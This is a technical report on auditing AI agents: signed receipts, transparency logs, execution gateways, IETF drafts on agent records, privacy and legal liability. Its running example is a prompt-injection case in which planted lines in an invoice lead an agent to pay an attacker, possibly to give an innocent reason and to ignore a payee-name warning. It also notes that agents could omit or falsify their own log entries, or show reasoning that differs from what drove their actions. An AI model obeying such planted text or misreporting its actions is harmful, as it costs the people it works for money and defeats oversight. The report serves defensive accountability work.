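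A service can also issue a second receipt for a genuine event by encrypting and signing it again, which might make one payment look like two. Under Sello, the principal should treat receipts as duplicates if they have the same key name, token hash, action type, input hash and output hash, and the same time to the second. This removes accidental copies, but a dishonest service can avoid the rule by putting a later time, which it sets itself, in the second receipt. The rule can also merge two genuine actions if an agent sends identical requests in the same second and gets identical replies. Banks can prevent this by including a unique payment number in each reply.

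If the firm loses its decryption key, it can no longer read its past receipts. Anyone could still verify that the bank signed something for a certain token, but not what the bank signed. Version 0.1 has no recovery mechanism, so the firm would have to keep a backup of the key, which a thief could use to read every receipt in the public log.

Encryption also complicates showing a receipt to a judge, who can check the bank's signature but can't read the body. To let the judge read it, the firm would do better to reveal only the key derived for that message than to hand over its secret key, which would expose all its other receipts. Figuera also suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator's key as well as the principal's, so that a regulator could read them without the principal's help. Nobody has built this extension.

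### The receipts for the doctored invoice

Suppose the bank issued a Sello receipt for the 1,940 euros. The firm decrypts the receipt, which contains the hash of the order and the bank's report of success for a payment at 09:12. To learn the account number, the firm needs the order, unless the bank put the number in one of the optional fields. If the order's hash matches the one in the receipt, the firm has the bank's signed statement that the bank received this order and carried it out.

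The receipt contains nothing about the doctored invoice, because the agent never sent the invoice to the bank. The receipt would look the same if the operator's employee had typed in the account number or if the supplier really had changed banks.

The bank could also have made the mistake. If the order named the supplier's real account and the bank paid the wrong one, the bank could sign a receipt containing the hash of an order that it had made up. The operator's signature on the original order would expose this, as long as the operator kept the signed order. Signet, an open-source project that Figuera describes, builds signing by both sides into its protocol. Since version 0.4, the server that provides a tool has signed its responses with its own key. (Figuera's comparison table nevertheless lists Signet as lacking a signature from the receiving service.)

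The auditor needs evidence about the invoice from wherever the agent got it. If the agent downloaded it from the firm's email provider at 09:08, the provider could issue its own Sello receipt, and the hash of its reply would cover the attachment. The auditor could then hash the saved file, confirm that it matches and read the planted lines. The operator couldn't have written this invoice after the dispute began, because the provider's receipt was in the log before then.

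The two receipts show that the agent downloaded the doctored invoice four minutes before the payment, but not that the model acted on it. The auditor can test that by replaying the model on the invoice, and the email provider's signature shows that the operator didn't choose the file to fit the output. The rest of the context, such as the operator's standing instructions, has no such signature. The operator could alter those instructions before handing them over, and the replay might then give a different account number.

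## Joining receipts into a complete record without exposing people

Suppose the agent in the invoice case made twenty payments last week, and the bank issued a Sello receipt for each. The firm searches the transparency log and gets only ten receipts, so the one for the payment to the attacker could be missing. Every signature is valid, every inclusion proof leads to the signed root, and the firm can decrypt every body. As Figuera points out, a log can pass all these checks while withholding the other ten receipts, because an inclusion proof shows only that a given receipt is in the log and can't reveal whether the search left others out.

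A search can also miss receipts without anyone cheating. The search may use a separate index that lacks some of the log's entries. Rekor, the log that Sello uses for now, doesn't index every field in an entry's header, so searching it by token hash may require extra software. The firm might also search one log when the bank submitted some receipts to another.

### Finding receipts that a log withholds

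A hash chain ties each receipt to all the earlier ones:

```
h_i = H(h_(i−1) || receipt_i)
```

Suppose the operator keeps the twenty receipts in such a chain and later removes number 8. All the hashes from h_8 onwards change, and a firm that had saved h_20 would notice. If the operator removes numbers 16 to 20 instead, the first fifteen still form a valid chain. A firm can detect this only if it saved one of the hashes from h_16 to h_20 or knows how many receipts there should be. If nobody outside saved a hash, the operator can remove any receipt and recompute the rest of the chain.

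Independent witnesses guard against a split view, where a log shows different people different versions. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a group of witnesses check and publicly log each statement before any client accepts it. If clients require signatures from seven of ten witnesses on each root, two conflicting roots would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses must have signed both.

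Clients can also compare the roots they receive, as in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020). *Fortress* (2026) uses existing connections, such as a messaging service's contact lists. Either all its users get the same root, or someone gets proof that the log misbehaved, which anyone can check. These methods ensure that the firm and the auditor see the same log, but the log could still return the same ten receipts to both.

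To deal with that, the log could sign its answer to each search, including, for example, a statement that these ten receipts are the only matches among its first five million entries. If the bank later produces an eleventh matching receipt from that range, the firm can prove the answer was false. The firm still has to get the missing receipt from somewhere else.

The firm can avoid this dependence by downloading every entry, recomputing the root, comparing it with the root the witnesses signed, and searching the entries for its own token hashes. A missing entry would change the root. But at 1,000 Sello receipts a second, the firm would have to download about 40 gigabytes a day to find twenty receipts.

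The bank could also submit each receipt to several independent logs. If the firm searched them all, it would miss a receipt only if every log omitted it.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A receipt removed after an outsider saved a later hash | A receipt left out before then |
| Witnesses or comparing roots | Different versions of the log for different people | A receipt that is in the log but not in the search results |
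| Signed answers | A false answer, once the missing receipt turns up | A missing receipt of which nobody has a copy |
| Full download | Any receipt in the log that a search didn't return | A receipt that the log never added |
| Several logs | A receipt that one log rejected or hid | A receipt that all the logs hid, or that nobody submitted |

Designs can combine these methods. The individual IETF draft *Agent Record* (2026) uses a hash chain, signed roots and outside witnesses, and doesn't treat the party keeping the record as trusted. Version 0.1 of Sello doesn't guarantee complete search results, so Figuera advises anyone who needs them, such as for a regulator, to add signed answers, full downloads or several logs.

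### Actions that produce no receipt

None of these methods would help if the agent had also made a payment through a second bank that doesn't issue receipts. The log would hold every receipt issued and still omit that payment. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. An empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere that doesn't issue receipts.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about records that the audited party signs, and cites a preprint that tested it with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure is expected, since it protects whatever the software writes.

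Numbering the entries reveals some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating agents, separate recorders observe calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries, so an auditor who receives entries 41, 42 and 44 can tell that 43 is missing. However, an action that bypasses the recorders leaves no gap, because it never gets a number.

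Figuera suggests that certain services could also send regular "heartbeat" receipts, even when the agent isn't using those services. Missing heartbeats during a session would be a sign that someone was suppressing receipts. But the operator could block the heartbeats too, and heartbeats would not show what the agent did in the meantime. Nobody has built this part of Sello.

It is therefore easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than to prove that it broke none. To prove that the agent exceeded its 2,000-euro limit, the auditor needs one authenticated payment above the limit and a complete list of the permissions the firm granted. Proving that it never did so requires independent records that would have shown any such payment. *Auditable Claims* adds that even these may not be enough without something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

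### A gateway with the only key

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, a preprint from the company AlphaBitCore, describe a way to build such a gateway. They separate the part of the system that plans an action from the parts that approve it, carry it out and record it. In the invoice case, a payment would go like this:

1. The firm sets out the agent's permissions in a contract.
2. The model proposes a payment.
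3. The gateway checks it against the contract and signs its decision.
4. If the gateway allows the payment, the effector, the only component with the credentials for the bank, sends an event to the recorder.
5. The recorder adds the event to a hash chain and returns a signed acknowledgement.
6. Only then does the effector send the payment order.

If only the recorder can pay, every payment has an entry that the recorder made beforehand. But if a copy of its credentials leaks, someone else can pay without leaving an entry, and the record will still look complete.

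The design aims at five guarantees:

| Guarantee | Meaning | The payment to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Every action with an effect had valid permission under the contract | The contract allowed the agent to pay suppliers |
| Path compliance | Every such action stayed within what the gateway approved | The gateway approved this payment |
| No effect after refusal | A refused action changed nothing | The gateway refused nothing |
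| History integrity | The record is an unaltered account of what happened | Nobody changed the entries |
| Replayability | Rerunning the system on the saved inputs gives the same result | The saved invoice leads to the same order |

The payment to the attacker can satisfy all five if the contract checks only the supplier's name and the amount. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract allowing harmful actions can produce a valid record of harm. Replay also requires the system to behave deterministically, which is hard to ensure when the operator rents its model through an API.

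The validator, the program that checks the record, can verify signatures and hashes, but it can't see events outside the record. The proof of security therefore includes three terms for failures that cryptography doesn't prevent. In simplified form:

```
P(a valid record violates a guarantee)
    ≤  P(broken cryptography) + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock
```

ε_trace is the probability that an action has no entry, ε_inputs the probability that the system used an undeclared input, and ε_clock the probability that the recorder's clock ran backwards. These probabilities depend on how well the operator runs the system, and the preprint gives no values for them. The bound also assumes that the recorder's key is safe. In the invoice case, the operator would probably run the recorder itself, so the auditor would want another company to run it instead.

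Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which raised the time for a single tool call from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds and the time for a batch of 50 from 61.2 to 63.9. A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression. The results table excludes saved inputs, such as documents and tool replies, from that figure, but according to an earlier passage they make up most of it. For agents with long contexts, the inputs could take 10 to 100 times as much space as the events.

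The validator rejected every record in 10,000 trials where actions had bypassed the gateway and in 10,000 where entries had been altered, reordered or deleted. It accepted all the unaltered records. Rhodes and Kang say that these results confirm the mechanism, "not a security property". The validator could detect the bypassing actions because they apparently appeared in the record without an approval. It would not have detected an action that was never recorded.

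### Records from the user, the agents and the services

An effector works inside one company's system, but many tasks involve several companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft, propose that everyone involved should record their own part. The draft has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including messages between agents.
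- **Action records** describe requests to tools and services at the point where they take effect.
- **Delegation records** describe who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** describe changes in permissions, such as a new approval or a revocation.

Each request carries an audit context, either in the access token or in a separate header, so that the records can be linked. The context identifies the whole task, the event that led to the request, the agent making the request, and the person or organisation the agent acts for. An auditor can then collect all the records with the same task identifier and trace the events back to the user's original request.

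An auditing service, which should be independent of the parties it records, signs the records and submits them to a transparency log. Alternatively, each agent can keep its own store and send copies to the agents it deals with. This needs no separate connection but requires more trust in the companies that run the agents.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which agent made the mistake.

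With some invented details, the records could look like this:

| Record | User's agent at fault | Agency's agent at fault | Airline's agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Cheap flight | Cheap flight | Cheap flight |
| User's agent to agency's agent | Any fare | Cheapest economy fare | Cheapest economy fare |
| Agency's agent to airline's agent | Any fare | Any fare | Cheapest economy fare |
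| Ticket | Business, non-cancellable | Business, non-cancellable | Business, non-cancellable |

The auditor reads each column from top to bottom to find where the request for a cheap fare first disappears. The interaction records and the airline's action record are enough for this. Delegation records may be less useful. The draft's sample contains a permission, `email.send`, and an expiry time. The equivalent permission for the flight might be `flight.book`, which would be the same in all three cases unless someone had added a price limit.

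The replies also matter. If the airline's agent said that only business class was left and the agency's agent accepted without asking, the agency's agent is at fault, even though it had requested the cheapest economy fare. An authorisation transition record could clear all three agents by showing that the user had approved a higher price during the booking.

The companies' records may also conflict. Suppose the user's agent recorded a request for the cheapest economy fare, but the agency's agent recorded a request for any fare. Both records can have valid signatures. If the user's agent signed each request when sending it, the auditor can ask the agency to produce a request for any fare with that agent's signature. If the requests weren't signed, the auditor may learn only that the error arose somewhere between the two agents.

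The draft states that it doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to keep records or operators who collude across all the roles. If the airline kept no records, the ticket would still be evidence of what the airline sold, but the auditor would have to rely on the agency's account of what the airline's agent had been asked to book.

### Recording the conversation and the reasoning

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that interaction records could use a format from another individual draft, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. It divides an agent's session into five types of entry. For the doctored invoice, they might contain:

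| Type of entry | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Message | "Process today's invoices" |
| Tool call | Open the invoice; later, pay 1,940 euros into account 73 |
| Tool result | The text of the invoice, including the planted lines |
| Reasoning | "The supplier has changed banks, so I should use the new account" |
| System event | Session starts, permissions change, session ends |

This is much more useful to an auditor than a list of tool names. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording that an action took place from recording enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry of "database call" that omits the query and the result shows that the action happened, but doesn't let an auditor reconstruct it. Here, the tool result would let the auditor read the planted lines.

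Each record also names the agent and, separately, the software that made the record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their draft requires software that records a conversation live to sign only at the end or at fixed checkpoints, and the signature can't reveal changes made before signing. More frequent checkpoints shorten the period in which someone can alter the record undetected.

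The reasoning entry needs particular caution. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an agent whose visible reasoning differs from the process that produced its actions, though they don't measure how often this happens. As with the explanations in Gupta's system, the signature protects only the wording. The planted lines could even have included an instruction to give an innocent reason. Some model companies also encrypt the reasoning, so the auditor needs their cooperation to read it.

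A better test would be to run the model several times on the saved context, then repeat the runs with the planted lines removed. If the attacker's account number appears only when those lines are present, they probably caused the payment, regardless of what the reasoning entry contains. The test requires access to the same model and a trustworthy copy of the rest of the context.

If an auditor uses a model to read the records, the model could also follow instructions planted in them, so the draft requires software to sanitise such content before using it in an agent's context.

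### What the joined records reveal

The records that let an auditor reconstruct the flight booking also create a privacy problem, because they show what the user wanted and connect the work of three companies. Flanagan argues that agents can reveal what people are trying to do, as well as what they did. An airline might learn from its website that someone looked at flights, but a full record of the agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a medical condition, has a spending limit, and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

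Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let different services combine what they know about a person. If a clinic, a landlord and a recruitment site all receive the same task or agent identifier, they or a data broker could link their records, even if none of them knows the person's name at first.

The audit context can also expose people. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, it can reveal to an outside company that a larger task exists, roughly how big it is, how its steps are connected and who took part earlier. The airline needs to know that it may sell a ticket, but not which agency or family member first handled the request.

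Encrypting the receipts helps only partly. In Sello, anyone can still see the token's hash, the log's address and which key signed a receipt. The key identifies the service, and the log adds the time. A receipt from a fertility clinic can therefore reveal something sensitive even if only the patient can read its contents.

Anyone who has the token can also compute its hash and find all its receipts. If an agent uses one token for a clinic and a pharmacy, each can discover from the log that the agent also visited the other. A separate token for each service would prevent this particular search. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, which lets people search a database without revealing what they are looking for. That would hide the patient's searches from the log, but it's not clear how it would stop the pharmacy from searching for the same token.

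The agents' own records have similar leaks. Birkholz and colleagues point out that their format leaves the session identifier, the agent's vendor and the times visible even when the contents are encrypted. Two companies that receive the same signed record can also use its signature to match their copies.

An append-only log makes deletion difficult. Data protection law can require a company to erase personal data, but removing an old entry changes the log's root and looks like tampering. Birkholz and colleagues suggest keeping personal data separate from the audit record and deleting it once the required retention period ends. The log would keep only a cryptographic commitment to the data, such as a hash.

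### Hiding the contents and the links

Putting only a hash in the log keeps the text out of public view, but outsiders can sometimes guess the text. Suppose a log contains the plain hash of each payment order, and each order consists only of an account number and an amount. With 200 known supplier accounts and every amount up to 2,000 euros, to the cent, there are 40 million possible orders. A laptop could hash them all in about a minute and find the one that matches.

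Adding a long random string, called a salt, makes guessing impractical:

```
commitment = H(salt || payment order)
```

The firm stores the order and the salt outside the log. If it later deletes every copy of both, nobody can feasibly recover the order from the hash. Whether the hash still counts as personal data is a legal question. The deletion also destroys evidence, since an auditor can't determine from the hash alone which account received the money.

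**Encrypting receipts to the principal** also hides guessable contents, and destroying the key makes them unreadable. But if the firm uses a single key, destroying it makes all the firm's receipts unreadable. Changing the key every month would let the firm erase one month at a time. The encrypted text stays in the log, so a thief who copied the key before the firm destroyed it could still read that month's receipts.

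Encrypting receipts to the principal also protects the principal better than it protects other people whose data is in them. For example, an invoice may name one of the supplier's employees, who has no control over the firm's key.

**Selective disclosure.** An auditor investigating the payment needs the invoice and the tool calls, but not the employee's unrelated questions about sick leave. If the operator signs one long record, removing those questions invalidates the signature. The operator can avoid this by signing a list of salted hashes, one per entry, as in AP2's mandates. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of IETF slides about the format, recommends storing each tool call separately when someone may need to redact details later.

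Selective disclosure barely affects the record's completeness, because each withheld entry still has a hash in the list. The auditor can see that an entry was withheld and ask an independent person to inspect it. Selective disclosure also seems to add little computing time, which A2Auth's tests measured in milliseconds. The greater risk is that the operator withholds the planted lines and claims to be protecting someone's privacy.

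**Different identifiers for each service.** The user's agent could derive a separate identifier for each service from a secret k:

```
id_clinic    = H(k || "clinic")
id_pharmacy  = H(k || "pharmacy")
```

Without k, the clinic and the pharmacy can't tell from these identifiers alone that both belong to the same agent, but someone who has k can show this to an auditor. The clinic and the pharmacy could still link the identifiers through other details that the agent uses with both, such as an email address, payment card or signing key.

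The auditor also depends on whoever holds the secret. If that is the operator, it could reveal the identifiers for nineteen services and leave out the twentieth. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the shared identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. This makes it harder to hide a service that kept a record, but it also lets those auditors follow the user across all the services that did.

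Even reporting a missing entry can expose it. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes a solution for the logs of website certificates. When such a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise with a timestamp. Someone who finds that the log broke its promise can produce a zero-knowledge proof that two neighbouring entries, x and z, leave no room for the missing entry y:

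```
position(z) = position(x) + 1
time(x) < time(y) < time(z)
```

This proves the omission without revealing the certificate. A similar method could let a patient report a missing receipt without revealing the clinic, but only if the log issued such promises and kept its entries in chronological order.

### When a service needs no identity

It is safest not to collect an identifier. The identity a service needs depends on its purpose, and Flanagan adds that sometimes the service may not need to identify the agent at all. For example, a website that offers agents a more convenient format needs to know only that its visitor is an agent.

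In the flight example, the agent might request fares from thirty airlines. None of them needs the traveller's name, the agent's identity or the reason for the trip to quote a public price. If an airline wants to limit searches, it could accept anonymous tokens that each allow a few requests. The airline that sells the ticket needs the passenger's name, and the user needs a receipt in case the ticket is wrong.

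The user's agent could therefore keep its search records private and attach an audit context only when it makes the booking. This would hide the trip from the other twenty-nine airlines, but it would also make some disputes harder to settle. If the user later suspects that the agent ignored a cheaper fare, the only record of that search may be the agent's own.

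## Standards, legal duties and reasons to adopt

The firm can use a bank receipt for the 1,940 euros only if the bank issues one and the firm's software can read it. Several standards bodies are working on common formats. Whether banks will use them depends more on legal requirements and on who benefits from the evidence than on the formats themselves.

### The audit proposal at the IETF

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session to form a working group, which can turn individual drafts into internet standards. The group would develop the architecture in which every party to a task keeps linked records. Kühlewind, of Ericsson, made the request with Birkholz and with Pam Dingle of Microsoft. They expected to build mostly on existing protocols, for example by adding an HTTP header for the audit context, with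 only the data model for the records being entirely new. The request lists six areas of overlap with existing IETF work, including OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the document's history gives no reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture on 7 September. It expires in March 2027 unless they renew it, and its intended status is "informational", so publication would not make it a standard.

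Flanagan confirms that the session took place after all in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. According to the IETF's agenda, it was exploratory, with no presentations of specific solutions, and 40 of its 90 minutes were for explaining and discussing the proposed charter. The chairs planned to put questions to the room afterwards. The IETF doesn't seem to have published a result by early December, so it is unclear whether a working group will follow.

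At a July session on protocols for communication between agents, the people in the room supported forming a working group but not its scope as written, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Even a group with an agreed scope can take years to publish a standard. HTTP Message Signatures, the standard for signing web requests, took nearly four years from the working group's first draft to publication.

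*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the two standards bodies than one might expect. Individual proposals overlap more. For example, three competing drafts propose ways to put facts about agents into X.509 certificates. A bank that supports one of these drafts now may have to replace it later, which is a good reason to wait.

### What NIST has heard so far

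In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which shows companies how to apply security standards, published a concept paper on identity and permissions for agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work.

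The responses were divided over whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones, and Galluzzo said the larger group wants to adapt them. Adapting seems right for identity, because companies already use SPIFFE and OAuth every day. The case is weaker for records that cross several companies, since even Kühlewind's proposal, which reuses much existing work, needs a new data model.

NIST has since published a summary of the responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI"), the centre accepts further comments on a rolling basis and is still deciding whether to build a demonstration. Galluzzo wants to begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated what to them. The project covers consumers as well as companies.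 In August, the centre had warned about people sharing too many of their own credentials with their agents.

Galluzzo spoke at a conference of the FIDO Alliance, which now looks after AP2 and Verifiable Intent. At the same event, iProov presented HAPS, an open specification that ties the approval of a specific action to a live scan of a person's face. iProov's technology chief, Dominic Forrest, argued that a passkey alone can't show whether a human or an agent gave the approval. A face scan would help if an agent had gained access to an employee's passkey, but not if the employee believed the doctored invoice.

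### What the law requires in a log

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has detailed rules on records, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, usually the system's developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
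| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. The duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

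Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the operator in the invoice case would have no duty to keep logs under these articles, even in 2028. A company whose agent screens job applications would have that duty.

The three articles also don't specify how to protect the logs. Article 12 requires the recorded events to help people spot risks and monitor the system after its sale and during its use. None of the articles mentions signatures, hash chains or outside witnesses, so a file that the provider's own administrators can edit might satisfy their wording. The required retention period is also short for a commercial dispute. In England, a company generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and the other side may have lawfully deleted the log before the company sues.

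Financial rules come closer to requiring the kind of evidence this report describes. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a full audit trail of every change. A broker must also give an outside company or a senior executive independent access to the records, so that they can provide them to the regulator on request. Before a 2022 amendment, only an outside company could fill this role. This arrangement is a weaker check than an independent witness who receives a copy of each record as the event happens.

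EU rules require "dynamic linking" for online payments. When a customer approves a payment, the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either must invalidate it. This is close to a signature on one exact action. But the rules exempt payment processes that only businesses can use, provided the national authority is satisfied with their security. The firm's payment API might well qualify, and the bank could then accept the agent's order without such a code.

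None of these rules requires an operator to sign each of an agent's actions or to have an independent party witness them.

### Contracts made by software

Software has long been legally able to form contracts. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of the terms. In their comments, the drafters anticipated programs that act autonomously and learn from experience, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

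Establishing whom the contract binds is harder. Under the same act, a record binds a person if it was "the act of the person", and a party may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. If the bank can show that only the firm's systems could have used the key that signed an order, it has good evidence that the order came from the firm. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) similarly accepts contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

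These rules work well when a program does what its user expects. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's commission on trade law, covers unexpected actions, though it has no force until a country enacts it. One provision bars the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The provision would probably apply to a shop that plants text to make agents buy its $199 headphones, but probably not to the bank that receives a doctored payment order, since a 1,940-euro payment to a supplier looks ordinary.

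### A signed log in court

A court will usually admit a log as evidence whether or not it is signed. In US federal courts, the party offering a log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. For a copied file, the certificate normally relies on the copy's hash matching the original's. The opponent can still argue that the log is wrong or incomplete.

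EU law gives some signatures more weight. Under the eIDAS regulation, a court can't reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic. The regulation goes further for "qualified" services, whose providers have passed an audit and work under a national supervisor:

| Qualified service | What a court presumes |
|---|---|
| Electronic seal, the equivalent of a signature for a company | The data is intact and came from that company |
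| Electronic timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data has not changed since |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are intact and in the right chronological order |

A presumption requires the opponent to prove the contrary. If the bank put a qualified seal and timestamp on its receipt, the operator would have to produce evidence that the receipt was false or backdated. With an ordinary signature, the bank gets no presumption and might have to call an expert to explain its keys and software.

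The ledger rule dates from 2024 and could in principle cover a transparency log. None of the presumptions covers whether the sealed statement is true or the record is complete. An AI agent can't be a signatory under eIDAS, which reserves signatures for human beings and seals for legal persons. The operator could have its software apply the company's seal automatically, and the company would then be responsible for whatever the seal covered.

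### Who bears the loss

If the parties in the invoice case are in the euro area, the firm would probably struggle to recover the money from the bank. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank executes an order correctly if it pays the account number given, even if the name beside the number belongs to someone else. The firm could argue that it never authorised the payment, since under the directive a bank's record that someone used the right credential is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. But business customers can waive this protection, and banks often ask them to do so in their contracts. A signed mandate with Rule A, which checks only the supplier's name and the amount, would further weaken the firm's argument.

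Another rule might have prevented the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. The doctored order combined the real supplier's name with the attacker's account, so the check would probably have produced a warning. When an agent makes the payment, however, the warning goes to the operator's software. If that software passes it to the model, the planted lines could include an instruction to ignore it. The operator should therefore use ordinary code, rather than the model, to stop the payment. If the bank failed to run the check, it might have to refund the money. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches.

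The supplier still has a claim for its 1,940 euros, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt. Courts sometimes make an exception if the supplier's carelessness helped the thief. *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) concerned $736,225 that a car dealer had wired to a hacker. A US appeals court held that the loss could depend on which side had been better placed to prevent the fraud.

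The operator's liability depends mainly on its contract with the firm, which may cap damages at a few months' fees. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account. For the harms it does cover, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives developers some reason to keep good logs.

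Even complete signed evidence can't establish who should have prevented the payment. The firm chose a weak rule, the operator built an agent that reads untrusted text, and the model company sold a model that sometimes follows instructions in such text. A court has to weigh each party's contribution unless their contracts divide the risk.

Consumers have somewhat better protection. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said at the FIDO conference that US shoppers currently rely on credit card rules when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase. Those rules cap a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An unwanted purchase may therefore count as authorised if the shopper gave the agent the card details. Biometric Update notes that the wider law on delegation was written for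 estate agents and other human representatives.

Companies can also use their terms to decide who bears the loss. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by a company that sells verifiable credentials, says Delta Air Lines lets agents book through a customer's account but holds the customer responsible for overseeing them. Under such terms, if the login was valid, the customer bears the loss no matter who or what misled the agent.

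### Who may issue credentials, and who accepts them

The bank knows the firm and can agree with it on whose certificates to accept. Most services have no such agreement with an agent's operator. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual IETF draft, describes the general case, in which an agent from organisation A calls a tool at organisation B. B has to evaluate a permission that depends on A's keys, even though the two organisations have no prior agreement.

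Governments face this problem too, because agents already deal with public services. Ukraine's Diia.AI, for example, lets citizens request an income certificate in a chat. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, has assessed how well existing systems can answer the questions that a public service must ask before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings, which also apply quite well to the invoice case:

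| Question | Eichholtzer's rating | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong | The accounts manager logs in with a national ID |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial | The firm |
| May this person represent the company? | Weak | Someone has to confirm that the accounts manager can commit the firm |
| Is this action within the agent's authority? | "To be built" | The payment to the attacker's account |

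Finland has a partial answer to the third question. Its public service Suomi.fi lets websites check in real time whether a person may act for a company. A signed credential can carry the same information and works without a connection to the register, but a service then needs another way to learn of a revocation. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, want international rules on these points. The ITU's new focus group on trust and identity for agents scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November.

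Eichholtzer also recommends that services keep a register of trusted agents. A single register would let services check agents and block rogue ones in one place. But whoever runs it can observe every check, charge for it and refuse to list a competitor, and an outage would disrupt every service that relies on it. Indicio raises most of these objections to central lists, but it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells an alternative in which each agent carries a credential tied to its user's government or bank ID. That alternative also depends on lists, because a shop in Brazil still has to know which Finnish banks and agencies can issue such credentials.

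Each EU country publishes a list of its qualified providers, and a qualified signature from one country is valid in all the others. A provider from outside the EU gets the same status only under a legal arrangement such as an international agreement. Without one, an operator in Singapore could still sign its agents' requests, and a European bank could choose to accept them, but the signatures would carry no legal presumption in a European court.

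Without credentials that work across borders, a company may have to cut off all its users to block some of them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days.

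Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the US agency that combats financial crime, now in some circumstances lets banks verify customers' identity with verifiable credentials and signed certificates. The decision concerns the customers themselves, so a bank would still need its own policy for customers' AI agents.

### Why services have little reason to issue receipts

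Figuera reports no adoption of Sello so far. The bank would have to write and maintain the software, guard another signing key and answer customers' questions, while the firm would get the benefit. Computing time can't be the main obstacle, since creating a receipt takes less than half a millisecond.

A receipt can also hurt the bank. If the bank pays the wrong account, the firm has a signed record of the error that the bank can't later revise. Without receipts, the firm would have to rely largely on the bank's own logs. A bank's lawyers might reasonably advise against creating such evidence voluntarily.

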